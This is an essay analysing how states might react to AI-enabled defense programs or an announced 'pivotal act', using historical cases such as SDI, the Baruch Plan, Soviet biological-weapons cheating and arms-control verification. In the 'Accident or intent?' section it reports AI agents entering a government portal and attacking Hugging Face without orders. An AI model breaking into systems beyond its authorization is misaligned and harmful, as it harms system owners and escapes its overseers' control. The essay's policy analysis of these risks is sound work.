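On March 23, 1983, President Reagan announced a research program to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete", which became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or Star Wars. It is a close precedent for announcing a plan to build defenses with technology that does not yet exist. In his speech, *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative* (1983), Reagan said that the United States sought neither military superiority nor political advantage. He admitted that defenses paired with offensive weapons could be seen as "fostering an aggressive policy", but he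 also promised to keep modernizing U.S. offensive weapons.

Soviet leaders immediately accused the United States of trying to take away their ability to retaliate. American intelligence agencies had the same worry about Soviet missile defenses. They judged in an estimate from that period that these defenses would not reliably stop a full American attack, but that Moscow would value them for blunting a weakened American retaliation.

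For a long time, historians knew what Soviet leaders had said in public but little about what they had ordered. Much of the writing on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) relied almost exclusively on American sources, according to *The Strategic Offense Initiative* in Physics Today. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, used the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's Central Committee on the defense industry. In his account, *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, the announcement of SDI had less effect than it seemed to.

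Reagan's announcement of the Strategic Defense Initiative in March 1983 led to almost no new Soviet weapons that year or the next. The Soviet Union proposed a ban on space weapons and stopped testing anti-satellite weapons, but it had already been working toward such a ban. It walked out of arms talks in late 1983 because American missiles were arriving in Europe. A Soviet commission of scientists and officials concluded that prototype laser and beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000.

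The defense industry was keener than the politicians. In July 1985 it won approval for two large programs, one for ground-based missile defense and one for space weapons. They were meant to develop the technology for a layered shield by 1995, with no commitment to build one. Podvig found that most of the projects already existed and that the ministries had bundled them together to get money more reliably, though on paper the programs were a massive answer to SDI. The space program even included the Mir space station.

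| Soviet program | When it began | What SDI changed |
|---|---|---|
| Missile defenses for Moscow and other centers | Approved in 1978 | Joined the 1985 package, then slowed from 1987 |
| Skif, a laser weapon in orbit | 1976 | Got a faster schedule in 1985; work stopped by September 1987 |
| Kontakt, an antisatellite rocket launched from a fighter jet | November 1984 | Nothing; it answered a different American weapon |
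| Naryad-V, antisatellite interceptors launched from silos | 1985 | New; one test flight in 1990 |
| Albatros, a missile with a gliding warhead | 1987 | New; the warhead flew in 1990 and again in 2004 |

Skif shows how quickly such a response could reverse. The Soviet government rushed a test version toward launch, then removed nearly all the weapon-related experiments in early 1987 because they weakened its position in arms talks. A software error kept the spacecraft from reaching orbit that May, which probably spared Moscow some diplomatic embarrassment.

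Soviet planners had found a cheaper answer. Two days after the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top leadership, asked for faster work on ways to defeat an American shield. Engineers proposed missiles that would burn out sooner or spin to spread a laser's heat, along with better decoys and weapons to attack the shield's satellites. One design would have split a missile into eight separately powered parts early in its flight, giving the shield more targets to hit. Most of these measures remained contingency plans, but knowing that they could work gave Soviet leaders the confidence to negotiate arms cuts.

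Podvig concludes that SDI did not help to end the Cold War. It obstructed arms control and strengthened the people in Moscow who gained from confrontation. It also led the Soviet Union to improve its missiles rather than give up on them, as some Americans had hoped it would. He found no sign that this response put measurable extra strain on the Soviet economy.

Others disagree about the value of the Strategic Defense Initiative. Gerold Yonas, its first chief scientist, always felt it played some role in ending the Cold War, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. In *Commemorating the Fortieth Anniversary of President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative Speech*, Dodge (2023) called it an audacious challenge to the belief that defenses are useless and destabilizing. Kataev's papers are one official's collection, so they could lack records of conversations among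 the top leaders. They are much better evidence of which weapons the Soviet Union built, which matters more for predicting how a rival would respond to an announcement.

The Soviet Union responded with an arms buildup, though a smaller and less novel one than it appeared to be. Nobody struck first, partly because the Soviet Union had time. It took about four years to move from alarm, through imitation, to cheap countermeasures, and the American shield did not exist at any point in those years. A state facing defenses that AI could design and build in months would have much less time to find a cheap countermeasure, and one might not exist.

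### Reagan's offer to share the shield

Reagan responded to Soviet fears by offering to share the missile defense technology. According to the Nuclear Museum, he first made the offer at the Geneva summit in 1985, but the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, did not find it credible. Later, at Reykjavik, Reagan proposed a treaty in which both sides would eliminate ballistic missiles and the United States would share the benefits of its defenses.

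This is close to what Drexler recommends. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records Gorbachev saying he could not take the offer seriously. He said the Americans would not even sell his country oil drilling equipment or milk factories, and that handing over their most advanced technology would be a "second American Revolution". Reagan said he would give up the project himself if he thought the benefits would not be shared. Gorbachev doubted that the president knew what the project contained.

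Reagan also pointed out that when the United States alone had nuclear weapons, it could have dictated to the whole world but had not. That was a reasonable argument about American character, but it did not change Gorbachev's position. Gorbachev wanted both sides to keep to the 1972 treaty for ten years and limit work on defenses to the laboratory. He said he did not fear the shield militarily and would answer it in a different way. He worried more about persuading his people and allies to accept cuts in missiles while the treaty limiting defenses was falling apart.

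The National Security Archive (2006) concluded from American and Soviet records that a deal on abolishing nuclear weapons would have needed "an exceptional level of trust" that neither side had. Gorbachev's remark about milk factories suggests, more specifically, that a rival will compare an offer to share defenses with what the other side already refuses to sell. If the United States promised to share an AI defense with China while refusing to sell it the chips to run one, the promise would sound to China much as Reagan's did to Gorbachev.

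### The same tool mends and breaks

AI makes Jervis's second question, whether defense can be told apart from offense, harder to answer in computer security than it was for missiles. To protect a program, an AI system reads the code, looks for mistakes, and tries inputs that might trigger them. It often then writes a working attack, because that is the surest way to prove a mistake is dangerous. An attacker would want the system to do the same things. The only difference is whether someone sends the results to the people who can fix the program or uses them to break in.

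Rivals also run much of the same software. If an American agency searches an operating system both countries use for flaws, it learns how to protect American computers and how to break into Chinese ones, and Beijing can't tell which it intends to do.

The tool's results are easier to judge. Software repairs, like Jervis's forts, protect against attacks but cannot be used to carry them out. An American company that published its repairs would protect Chinese users too. Rivals could therefore tell a defensive cyber program from an offensive one by its results if its owners published every flaw they found, but rivals could not tell whether the owners had kept a few back.

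In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, then researchers at Oxford, argued that as both sides invest more, the growing investment can help attackers at first and defenders later. In an invasion, for example, when both armies are small, the defender cannot cover the whole border and the attacker can find a gap, but the gaps close as both armies grow.

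Searching for software flaws can follow the same pattern. Suppose a program has ten serious flaws, and each side finds any given flaw with the same probability, independently of the other. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, and the attacker gets in if it finds even one that the defender missed.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Chance that the attacker gets in |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
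| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

At first, better tools mostly help the attacker, who needs only one opening. Once both sides can find nearly every flaw, the defender misses few that an attacker could use. This supports Drexler's hope that defense could win with enough AI, but the world may first have to pass through a dangerous period when attackers have the advantage. The illustration also favors defenders because it assumes that they install every repair immediately and that nobody writes new software with new flaws.

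### Giving defenders a head start

Developers can try to shorten the dangerous period by giving chosen users the strongest tools first. In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber risk. It restricted the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI plans to widen access through its Daybreak program.

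The illustration shows why a head start is attractive. If both sides find half the flaws, the attacker gets in 94 percent of the time. If the defender has a better tool and finds 90 percent of the flaws, the attacker gets in 40 percent of the time. But a government outside the chosen group would have to consider that the group might use its better tool to attack. The group would then find 90 percent of the flaws in that government's software while the government found only half, and the group would get in more than 99 percent of the time.

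A policy that makes the group's members safer can make outsiders less safe, even if nobody in the group intends harm. Foreign governments also learn from the public risk rating that the tool exists and is dangerous. Reserving a cyber tool for users whom an American company has approved would support the Chinese complaint that countries ahead in AI hold the others back. Releasing the tool to everyone would remove this complaint, but criminals would get it along with governments.

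### Accident or intent?

Better tools will not help a government judge an attack if the government cannot tell whether anyone ordered it. In 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal. Australia is a close ally of the United States, so its officials had good reason to believe that no American had sent the agent. Chinese officials would have had less reason to believe that if the agent had entered one of their portals.

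Investigators who suspect an accident usually look for signs of clumsiness. When a fault sends a missile off course, the wreckage contains the fault. But an AI agent that breaks into a system without orders may do so methodically, so the victim's records could look just like those of a planned operation. The agents that attacked Hugging Face that July were not clumsy. The evidence of whether an agent's developers intended an attack is in their own records, which a foreign government cannot open.

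Outsiders would still have some clues about whether an intrusion was deliberate. A developer that reports the intrusion before the victim notices it looks more innocent than one that waits. An agent that also entered systems of no interest to spies was probably acting on its own. But a spy agency could add a few pointless targets as cover, and each real accident makes "our agent did it by itself" a more believable excuse for a deliberate attack. Governments therefore risk either excusing deliberate intrusions or retaliating against accidents. Jervis warned that when a state wrongly takes another's behavior as proof of aggression, it arms with less restraint and makes cooperation harder.

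An announced plan would change how a rival interprets an accident such as an AI agent straying into a foreign data center. If a laboratory had said that it intended to disable everyone else's chips, the stray agent would look like practice for doing so. The laboratory could produce its records, but few governments would accept them as proof of an accident. A laboratory known for building defenses could more easily explain the stray agent, unless its defensive work involved monitoring foreign networks. Its agents would then be in those networks deliberately, and a rival would have to judge whether they were there to monitor or to sabotage.

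The evidence suggests that rivals would most likely respond to a defensive buildup by building up their own arms. SDI was a plan for a one-sided shield against the Soviet Union's main deterrent. The Soviets responded with better missiles and anti-satellite weapons, and negotiations stalled, but they did not attack. A program that repairs public software and screens DNA orders would probably provoke a much weaker response, because rivals can see what it does and would benefit from some of it. Missile defenses and privately held cyber tools would provoke a stronger one. If AI made them work within months, rivals would not have the four years that Soviet planners took to calm down.

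Announcing a pivotal act would show rivals that the AI was meant for the use they feared most. Like the Soviet engineers, they could start at once on cheap countermeasures, such as hiding and dispersing their chips. If nobody announced anything, the ambiguity itself would do harm, because a secret pivotal act and an honest defensive program could both begin with a powerful AI and many factories. A rival that thought the first was possible would have reason to distrust the second.

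## Whether other states would join or oppose a coalition offering AI defense

A state that fears another's AI defenses can build weapons of its own, as the Soviet Union did after Reagan announced Star Wars, or it can look for allies. The builders of the defenses would want allies too. Most governments have no leading AI company, so they could not carry out a pivotal act or build a full set of defensive services. But both sides would want their money, minerals, electricity, territory for sensors and votes in international bodies. Political scientists disagree about which side such states usually choose.

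### Balancing against power or against threat

In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz expected that secondary states, when free to choose, would "flock to the weaker side" because the stronger side threatens them. This is called balancing, and joining the stronger side is called bandwagoning. Waltz added that joining the weaker side protects states only if that side can become strong enough to deter an attack.

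Balance-of-power theory implies that a coalition leading the world in AI would push other states toward its rivals, however well it behaved. *Testing Theories of Alliance Formation* (Walt, 1988) argues that the theory fits the history of alliances badly. In the First World War, Britain, France and Russia had 27.9 percent of the world's industrial production, while Germany and Austria had 19.2 percent. After the United States joined and Russia left, the countries fighting Germany had 51.7 percent. In 1950 the United States produced about 40 percent of the world's output and the Soviet Union 13.5 percent, yet most rich countries sided with the Americans.

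Walt argues that states balance against the most threatening state, which may not be the most powerful one. The threat depends on a state's size, how close it is, how well it can attack, and how aggressive others think it is. Germany was weaker than its enemies in both world wars, but its behavior made it more dangerous.

Walt's evidence came mostly from the Middle East and Southwest Asia after 1945. In 1946, the Soviet Union supported a breakaway government in northern Iran. Iran's prime minister, Ahmad Qavam, first tried to accommodate the Soviets by agreeing to an oil deal and bringing three members of the pro-Soviet Tudeh Party into his cabinet. When this achieved little, he expelled them in October and prepared to retake the north. The United States had given him advice but few commitments, and one American ambassador had said that it could not give Iran "an insurance policy against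 all dangers". Walt concluded that Iran's wish to resist the Soviet Union did not depend much on American promises. If so, countries that already fear a nearby power might accept an offer of AI defense even if they had doubts about the coalition offering it.

Walt also thought bandwagoning was more likely when a state is too weak to affect the outcome, no useful ally is available, or the war is nearly decided. Much of the world might meet all these conditions if one side gained an overwhelming lead in AI.

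### Joining for gain

In *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994), Randall Schweller objected that Walt had studied only states facing a serious threat. He argued that other states join the stronger side because they expect to gain from it. Louis XIV promised Charles II of England £225,000 a year and some territory to join a war against the Dutch. In 1806 Napoleon enlarged Bavaria and several other middle-sized German states at the expense of their tiny neighbors, and the enlarged states joined him willingly.

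Schweller thinks that whether a state joins depends on whether it is satisfied with the existing order. Satisfied states join a coalition that defends that order, even when the coalition is the stronger side. Dissatisfied states prefer a rising power that promises to change it. States forced to join make poor allies and leave as soon as they can. Schweller thinks Napoleon created the alliance that defeated him by repeatedly attacking countries that would have been content to follow him.

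The disagreement bears on Amodei's plan to win countries over with a share of AI's benefits. Walt tested whether aid wins allies and found that it made relatively little difference on its own. Schweller would expect rewards to work better, but mainly on states that the coalition's aims already suit. A weak government might also join to protect itself from its own people. Deborah Larson, whose work Schweller discusses, argued that an alliance with a great power can help a shaky regime against domestic rivals. AI surveillance would clearly benefit such a regime, but a coalition that rules out AI-powered repression could not offer it.

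Many governments might do nothing. In a later article, *Unanswered Threats*, Schweller examined states that fail to notice a danger, ignore it or respond feebly. He found this most likely where a country is divided and domestic politics constrains its leaders. Many of the countries that would have to react to an announced AI plan fit that description.

### A lead too large to oppose

Waltz's condition about the weaker side suggests that a large enough lead could prevent balancing altogether. Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, made this case about the United States after the Soviet collapse. He argued that American dominance was durable and peaceful, while many scholars expected it to be short-lived and to cause conflict. He saw American withdrawal from world affairs as the main danger. He and Stephen Brooks later argued that Washington could press hard for changes to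 the international system without provoking others to unite against it, according to a *Cambridge Review of International Affairs* special issue on their book (2011). As evidence, the issue cites the fall in European defense spending after the Cold War and other states' continued cooperation with Washington after it invaded Iraq.

Wohlforth's argument is probably the best scholarly support for Amodei's hope that a big enough lead would persuade rivals to give up competing. But the United States reached its position in the 1990s because the Soviet Union collapsed, not by overtaking a rival, and no other state had a chance to prevent it. A coalition seeking an equivalent lead in AI would have to pass through a period when others could still stop it. Walt (1985), in *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power*, wrote that states risk their survival if they fail to curb a potential dominant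 power before it becomes too strong. Wohlforth's argument could therefore be right about a lead that already exists but not apply to one that a coalition has only announced a plan to get.

Russia and China also kept their nuclear deterrents during the period Wohlforth described, and an AI lead might take them away.

### How threatening each plan would look

Walt's four factors are rough, but we can use them to compare the two plans from the point of view of a state without its own advanced AI.

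| Factor | Coalition offering AI defense | Actor announcing a pivotal act |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Large, and larger with each new member | Perhaps only one company now, but expecting to outmatch everyone |
| Proximity | Sensors and interceptors stand near the members' neighbors | Every country with chips is within reach |
| Offensive ability | Depends on what else the coalition builds | Enough to disable chips everywhere |
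| Perceived intentions | Protective toward members, uncertain toward outsiders | Openly hostile to all other AI projects |

The coalition's main problem is its size. Each new member makes the others safer but further isolates the remaining outsiders, so successful recruitment could frighten the last few states into forming their own alliance. The coalition can make itself less threatening by leaving out weapons or by admitting any state that applies.

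Distance has helped the United States in the past, since an ocean separates it from most of the countries that might fear it. Cyberattacks cross oceans easily, so distance may protect a country less from an AI attack than from an army.

The announcement mainly affects how others perceive the announcer's intentions. Robert Kaufman argued that democracies in the 1930s were slow to balance against Hitler, contrary to Walt's theory. Walt replied that Hitler's aims were unclear before the Munich agreement of 1938, and that the democracies responded vigorously once Germany had taken the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939. If Walt is right, opposition forms faster when aims are clear. Announcing a pivotal act makes the announcer's aims clear before they have the power to carry it out.

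The announcer would also have little to offer potential allies. It could promise to leave a friendly country's chips alone, but then somebody there could build the dangerous AI the act was meant to prevent. It could promise a share of the wealth afterward, but nobody could make it keep the promise. A state without AI projects might privately welcome the act if it feared everyone's AI, though it would have no part in it. States with a lot to lose could cooperate against the announcer by sharing intelligence, helping with sabotage or pressuring the announcer's home government.

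### What a protected state gives up

A state that joined a defensive coalition would depend on somebody else's AI. The supplier could switch the service off during a dispute or read any data the system collects, which may include data from the state's military networks. Refusing to join might leave a state open to attacks that its neighbors no longer had to worry about.

An invented example shows how the choice depends on a state's strength. Suppose a country's own defenses would stop half of all serious attacks, and the coalition's would stop 95 percent. If the country joins, it lets its own defenses decay until they would stop only 20 percent. Let *q* be the chance that the coalition's service is off when an attack comes. Joining is safer if

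(1 − *q*) × 0.95 + *q* × 0.20 > 0.50,

which means that *q* must be below 60 percent. Even an unreliable supplier would be worth having. For a stronger country that could stop 85 percent of attacks by itself, *q* must be below about 13 percent.

A country that kept its own defenses as a backup would be safer inside the coalition than outside it at any value of *q*, though it would pay for two systems and the supplier could still monitor it. So a coalition that let members keep their own defenses would attract more countries than one that asked them to rely on it alone.

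If the attack China fears most would come from the United States, an American defense service would presumably be off when the attack came, so *q* is close to 1. AI defense, the coalition's most attractive feature for other countries, is therefore worth almost nothing to China, the country the coalition most needs to reassure.

Allies have a similar dependence on the United States, which promises to defend them with its nuclear weapons. They have usually worried that the promise was too dangerous for the United States to keep. In 1961 Charles de Gaulle asked President Kennedy whether he would trade New York for Paris. France had already tested its own bomb, while West Germany and Japan accepted American protection and did not build one. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s in return for written assurances, but Russia invaded it in 2014.

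A promise of AI defense would be easier to believe than a nuclear guarantee, because stopping a cyberattack on an ally need not put the supplier's own cities in danger. But AI defense would also place the supplier's software inside the ally's ministries, and because defensive services have to work every day, the supplier would have constant leverage. In March 2025 the United States suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week after a public quarrel between the two presidents. Ukraine was at war, and its European allies could not replace everything it had lost.

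Published software patches carry much less of this risk, because nobody can take them back once a country has installed them. But states could benefit from the patches without joining the coalition, so it would have less to bargain with.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, publicly offered to give them up. This is probably the closest precedent for the only holder of a technology announcing a plan to stabilize the world. American officials knew their monopoly was temporary. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of the government's wartime science, had thought the American and British lead would last at most three or four years.

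The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on June 14. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, inspect and license other nuclear work, and spread the peaceful benefits of atomic energy. Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives, because Baruch thought it had to lead the world in atomic knowledge to recognize cheating. It would spread its plants and stockpiles around the world so that no one country housed them all.

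Baruch insisted on swift punishment for violators and wanted no country to be able to veto it. He warned that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its knowledge, but only once an "adequate system" of control and punishment was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a different order. The American ambassador in Moscow, Smith (1946), reported that Gromyko wanted an agreement to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks.

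| | American plan | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| Comes first | International control of materials and plants, with inspection | A ban on atomic weapons and destruction of existing ones |
| Comes later | The United States stops making bombs and disposes of its stock | International control |
| Punishing violators | No veto | Decisions stay in the Security Council, where the veto applies |

On July 24 Gromyko rejected the American plan. Nuremberg.Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), which takes the Soviet side, explains that the Authority would have decided by majority vote outside the Security Council, and that the United States clearly had the majority. Other delegates privately criticized the clause removing the veto as "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*.

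The order of the steps would have troubled any rival. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium deposits and admit foreign inspectors while the United States still had its bombs. Baruch's offer was also subject to American constitutional processes, so the Senate could have refused to ratify the treaty. Even if the plan had worked, American scientists would still have known how to build a bomb, and Soviet scientists would not yet have learned. The United States also made itself harder to trust by testing bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on July 1 and again on the day after Gromyko's rejection.

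The Soviet Union might have refused a better plan too. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the negotiations closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. The Soviet position moved a little in November 1946, when Molotov proposed that the Security Council create a body for international control. But Stalin had ordered a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, and a state that expects to catch up in a few years has little reason to accept permanent restrictions. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, about when Bush and Conant would have predicted.

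The Soviet program was already under way, so we can't conclude from the refusal that announcing the plan started or sped up the race. The refusal does show that a rival can turn down an offer from a country far ahead of it without attacking that country. Soviet diplomats argued, made counterproposals and blamed the Americans while Soviet engineers kept building in secret.

The Baruch Plan is an imperfect guide to how states would respond to AI defense, because Baruch told the delegates that no adequate defense against the bomb existed. He proposed to control the weapon at its source and punish violators, which is closer to MIRI's treaty than to Drexler's services. A government that could have protected its cities might have cared less about keeping its veto. The Soviet refusal is better evidence of which terms rivals reject, such as giving up their own program first and accepting punishment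 by a body they do not control. Reagan met similar distrust when he later offered to share missile defenses.

Most other governments did not share the Soviet objections. When the commission voted on a report based on the American proposals at the end of 1946, ten of its twelve members supported it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

America's treatment of Britain may be a better warning for a coalition than the Soviet refusal. British scientists had helped build the first bombs, but in August 1946 an American law cut off nearly all nuclear cooperation with other countries. Within six months the British government secretly decided to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. Britain remained an American ally, but it no longer relied on the Americans to share the technology.

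### Choosing sides in 2025 and 2026

No government has offered other countries a full AI defense, but both the United States and China have offered them AI. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for exporting complete American packages of chips, models, software and standards to countries willing to join an American AI alliance. The same day, an executive order directed the Commerce Department to set up a program for these exports. Three days later, in Shanghai, the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization open to all countries, and warned that AI could become a game for only a few countries and companies.

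In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a group that works on supply chains for chips, minerals and AI. Japan, South Korea, Australia and Britain were among the first to sign. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026, and India joined in February. Walt's theory explains Japan and India fairly well, since both are near China and have territorial disputes with it. The Gulf states are far from China and have good relations with it. They wanted advanced chips, which fits Schweller's account better.

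The United Arab Emirates has shown that a middle power will make concessions for access to American AI. Its leading AI company, G42, agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In May 2025 the Emirates and the United States announced plans for a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and that November Washington approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to G42, with security conditions. But the Emirates has not sided with the United States on everything. In 2024 it joined BRICS, whose founding members include China, Russia and India.

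Malaysia was more openly caught between the United States and China. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced a project using AI chips from the Chinese company Huawei, but her office withdrew the remarks almost immediately. Two months later Malaysia began requiring permits for exports of American AI chips, which US officials suspected were passing through the country to China.

These governments had seen how quickly the supplier's terms could change. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that gave 18 close partners nearly free access to advanced chips and limited most other countries, including Poland, a NATO member. The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May, before most of it had taken effect. Such changes give a country good reason to keep a second supplier. Many Chinese companies let anyone download their models, and China cannot switch off a model that a country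 already runs on its own computers.

Europe has fewer options than its wealth suggests. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Ferguson (2026) wrote that it has really only one AI company, Mistral, whose best model then ranked 114th on one leaderboard. He also quotes a White House document from March 2026 that refers to a national strategy "to achieve global AI dominance". Allies could read the phrase as aimed at China, though it doesn't exclude them. Ferguson estimates that roughly half of President Trump's public statements are bluffs, which would make it hard for allies to rely on American promises of protection.

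So far, the evidence fits states joining the leader for gain, while hedging somewhat, better than it fits states balancing against the leader. But buying American chips is easier for a government to accept than letting foreign AI guard its networks, because a state can use the chips for trade and keep them out of its military.

The record suggests that many weaker states, especially those that already fear a neighbor, would join a coalition offering AI defense, while others would take what they could from it and keep a second supplier. A few strong rivals would probably refuse and might build their own bloc, turning an arms buildup between two countries into one between two groups. How many states joined the rival bloc would depend partly on whether coalition members were free to leave and could keep their own defenses.

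Anyone who announced a pivotal act would attract fewer allies than a coalition offering AI defense. Governments with AI industries, including some of the announcer's allies, would have the clearest reason to work together against the announcer. Others would probably do very little, because they are weak, divided or unconvinced. Opposition from even a few capable states might be enough to stop the plan, since they would have to stop only one project and would know from the announcement which one it was.

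## Secret programs under a treaty

A state that dislikes a plan can sign an agreement and break it in secret, rather than arm openly against the plan or join others who do. The Soviet Union cheated this way with biological weapons for about twenty years, on a scale that Western governments badly underestimated.

### Biopreparat

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in November 1969. In April 1972 the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans members from developing, producing or storing germs and toxins as weapons. The treaty provides no inspectors. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

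The Soviet Union was starting to expand a biological weapons program begun in the 1920s when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. That account summarizes the standard history, a 2012 book by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. Leading Soviet biologists had persuaded the government that genetic engineering, then brand new, could produce better weapons. By 1974 the government had set up Biopreparat, which was officially a civilian organization for vaccines and other medical products but had military officers in its top posts. Some of its institutes did make these products, so the cover story was hard to disprove.

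Kenneth Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy director for science, said that about 70,000 people worked on biological weapons across the Soviet state, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. About 40,000 of them were in Biopreparat, including 9,000 scientists and engineers. Another 15,000 worked in military institutes, and 10,000 in the agriculture ministry worked on weapons against crops and livestock. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of the 2012 book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, gives a similar total of 65,000.

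Many of these people knew little about the program as a whole. It had separate codenames for weapons against people (Ferment) and against animals and plants (Ekology). In a paper for the National Defense University, Zilinskas explained that Biopreparat's scientists learned about the planning from what military colleagues let slip at work or in relaxed moments. He and Leitenberg later reconstructed much of the story from interviews with these scientists.

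In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, killed at least 68 people, according to the National Security Archive. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Reports of the outbreak reached the West that October, and American agencies came to suspect that spores had escaped from a military laboratory in the city. Washington and Moscow argued about the cause through the 1980s, and some prominent American scientists found the meat story believable. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) contains declassified American documents on the affair.

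Foreign scientists could not settle the question until Russia let them into the city after the Soviet collapse. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) mapped where the victims had lived and worked. Most had been in a narrow strip running south from the military site to the edge of the city, and livestock had died farther south along the same line. The line matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak, and bad meat would not have produced this pattern.

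By then defectors had exposed the program. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed that the Soviet effort was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. The British and American governments protested, mostly in private. Internal Soviet papers published by the National Security Archive in 2010 show that top leaders debated how to continue the cover-up. In January 1991 the Soviet government let British and American experts visit four Biopreparat sites, after staff had prepared for the visits. Alibek defected the following year.

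Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak. In 1992 he admitted that the program existed, blamed the military for the deaths and ordered an end to the offensive work. Leitenberg and Zilinskas concluded that officials did not obey the order. That September, Russia promised to open its facilities to British and American visitors, but it never let them into the main military laboratories.

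### Why the Soviet Union signed and cheated

Without inspectors, cheating was hard to detect. American satellites could photograph the sites, but a weapons plant and a vaccine plant look much the same from above. The treaty also allows defensive research, so a country that cheated could claim that anything a visitor noticed was defensive.

Soviet officials also believed that the Americans were cheating. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that the historians suggested American intelligence had encouraged this belief by spreading false stories about a secret American program. Soviet officials appear to have produced more of an anthrax weapon because they thought the United States was doing the same. Alibek wrote that he believed this too until December 1991, when he toured the former American weapons sites and found nothing in use.

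The belief can't fully explain the Soviet program, which was decades older than the treaty and whose scientists had their own reasons to want money for genetics. Soviet propaganda had also been accusing the United States of using germ weapons since 1949, and all of those accusations were fabrications, as Leitenberg told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). But because the treaty had no inspectors, the Soviet Union could cheat and the United States had no good way to prove that it had stopped, so Soviet officials could go on believing that they were only keeping up.

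Treaty inspections can fail if inspectors look only where the inspected state lets them. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq moved to methods of enriching uranium that did not need a reactor. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and international inspectors kept checking its declared sites. They missed the undeclared work, some of it inside a complex they were visiting. The world learned how far the program had got only after Iraq's defeat in 1991, when inspectors could go almost anywhere and an Iraqi defector had described the equipment.

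The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is the most encouraging comparison. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, and destroyed almost 2,700 by 1991. Inspectors counted missiles at the bases and watched the two sides destroy them. For thirteen years, each country also kept a team at the gate of a missile factory in the other. Because the treaty banned the whole class, finding even one missile would have proved a violation, and inspectors at the gate did not need to see how the factory worked. Political change in Moscow probably helped as well. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Jane Vaynman argues that uncertainty from leadership changes or unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network.

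The inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 Washington accused Russia of testing a banned missile, and it left the treaty in 2019.

### The price of being inspected

In theory, rivals should often prefer an agreement to an arms race, because both would save money. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why rivals seldom reach one. An agreement needs monitoring to show that each state is complying, but the same monitoring can show an enemy where a state's weapons are and how to destroy them. Often, any monitoring thorough enough to reassure one side would reveal too much to be safe for the other.

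Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state would gain 30 by cheating undetected and lose 20 if caught. It will comply if its chance of being caught is above 60 percent. Suppose also that inspectors must see 30 sites a year to reach that chance, and that each site makes a successful surprise attack on the state 0.1 percentage points more likely. If the state would lose 200 in such an attack, its expected loss from inspections is 30 × 0.001 × 200 = 6. A state that would save only 5 by arming less will refuse the treaty, even if it never meant to cheat. If inspectors could do the same job while revealing half as much, the expected loss would fall to 3 and the state would agree.

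A state that refuses inspection for fear of being spied on looks the same as one that is cheating. Coe and Vaynman found a tradeoff between verification and security in the great powers' rivalry between the world wars, in the Cold War, and in Iraq after 1991. These cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Iraq's fears were reasonable, because American intelligence used the UN inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that their main results hold when both sides can arm.

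The biological weapons treaty later had the same problem. Its members spent years drafting an inspection system, and in 2001 the United States rejected the draft, partly because visits could expose its defensive research and its companies' secrets without reliably catching violators.

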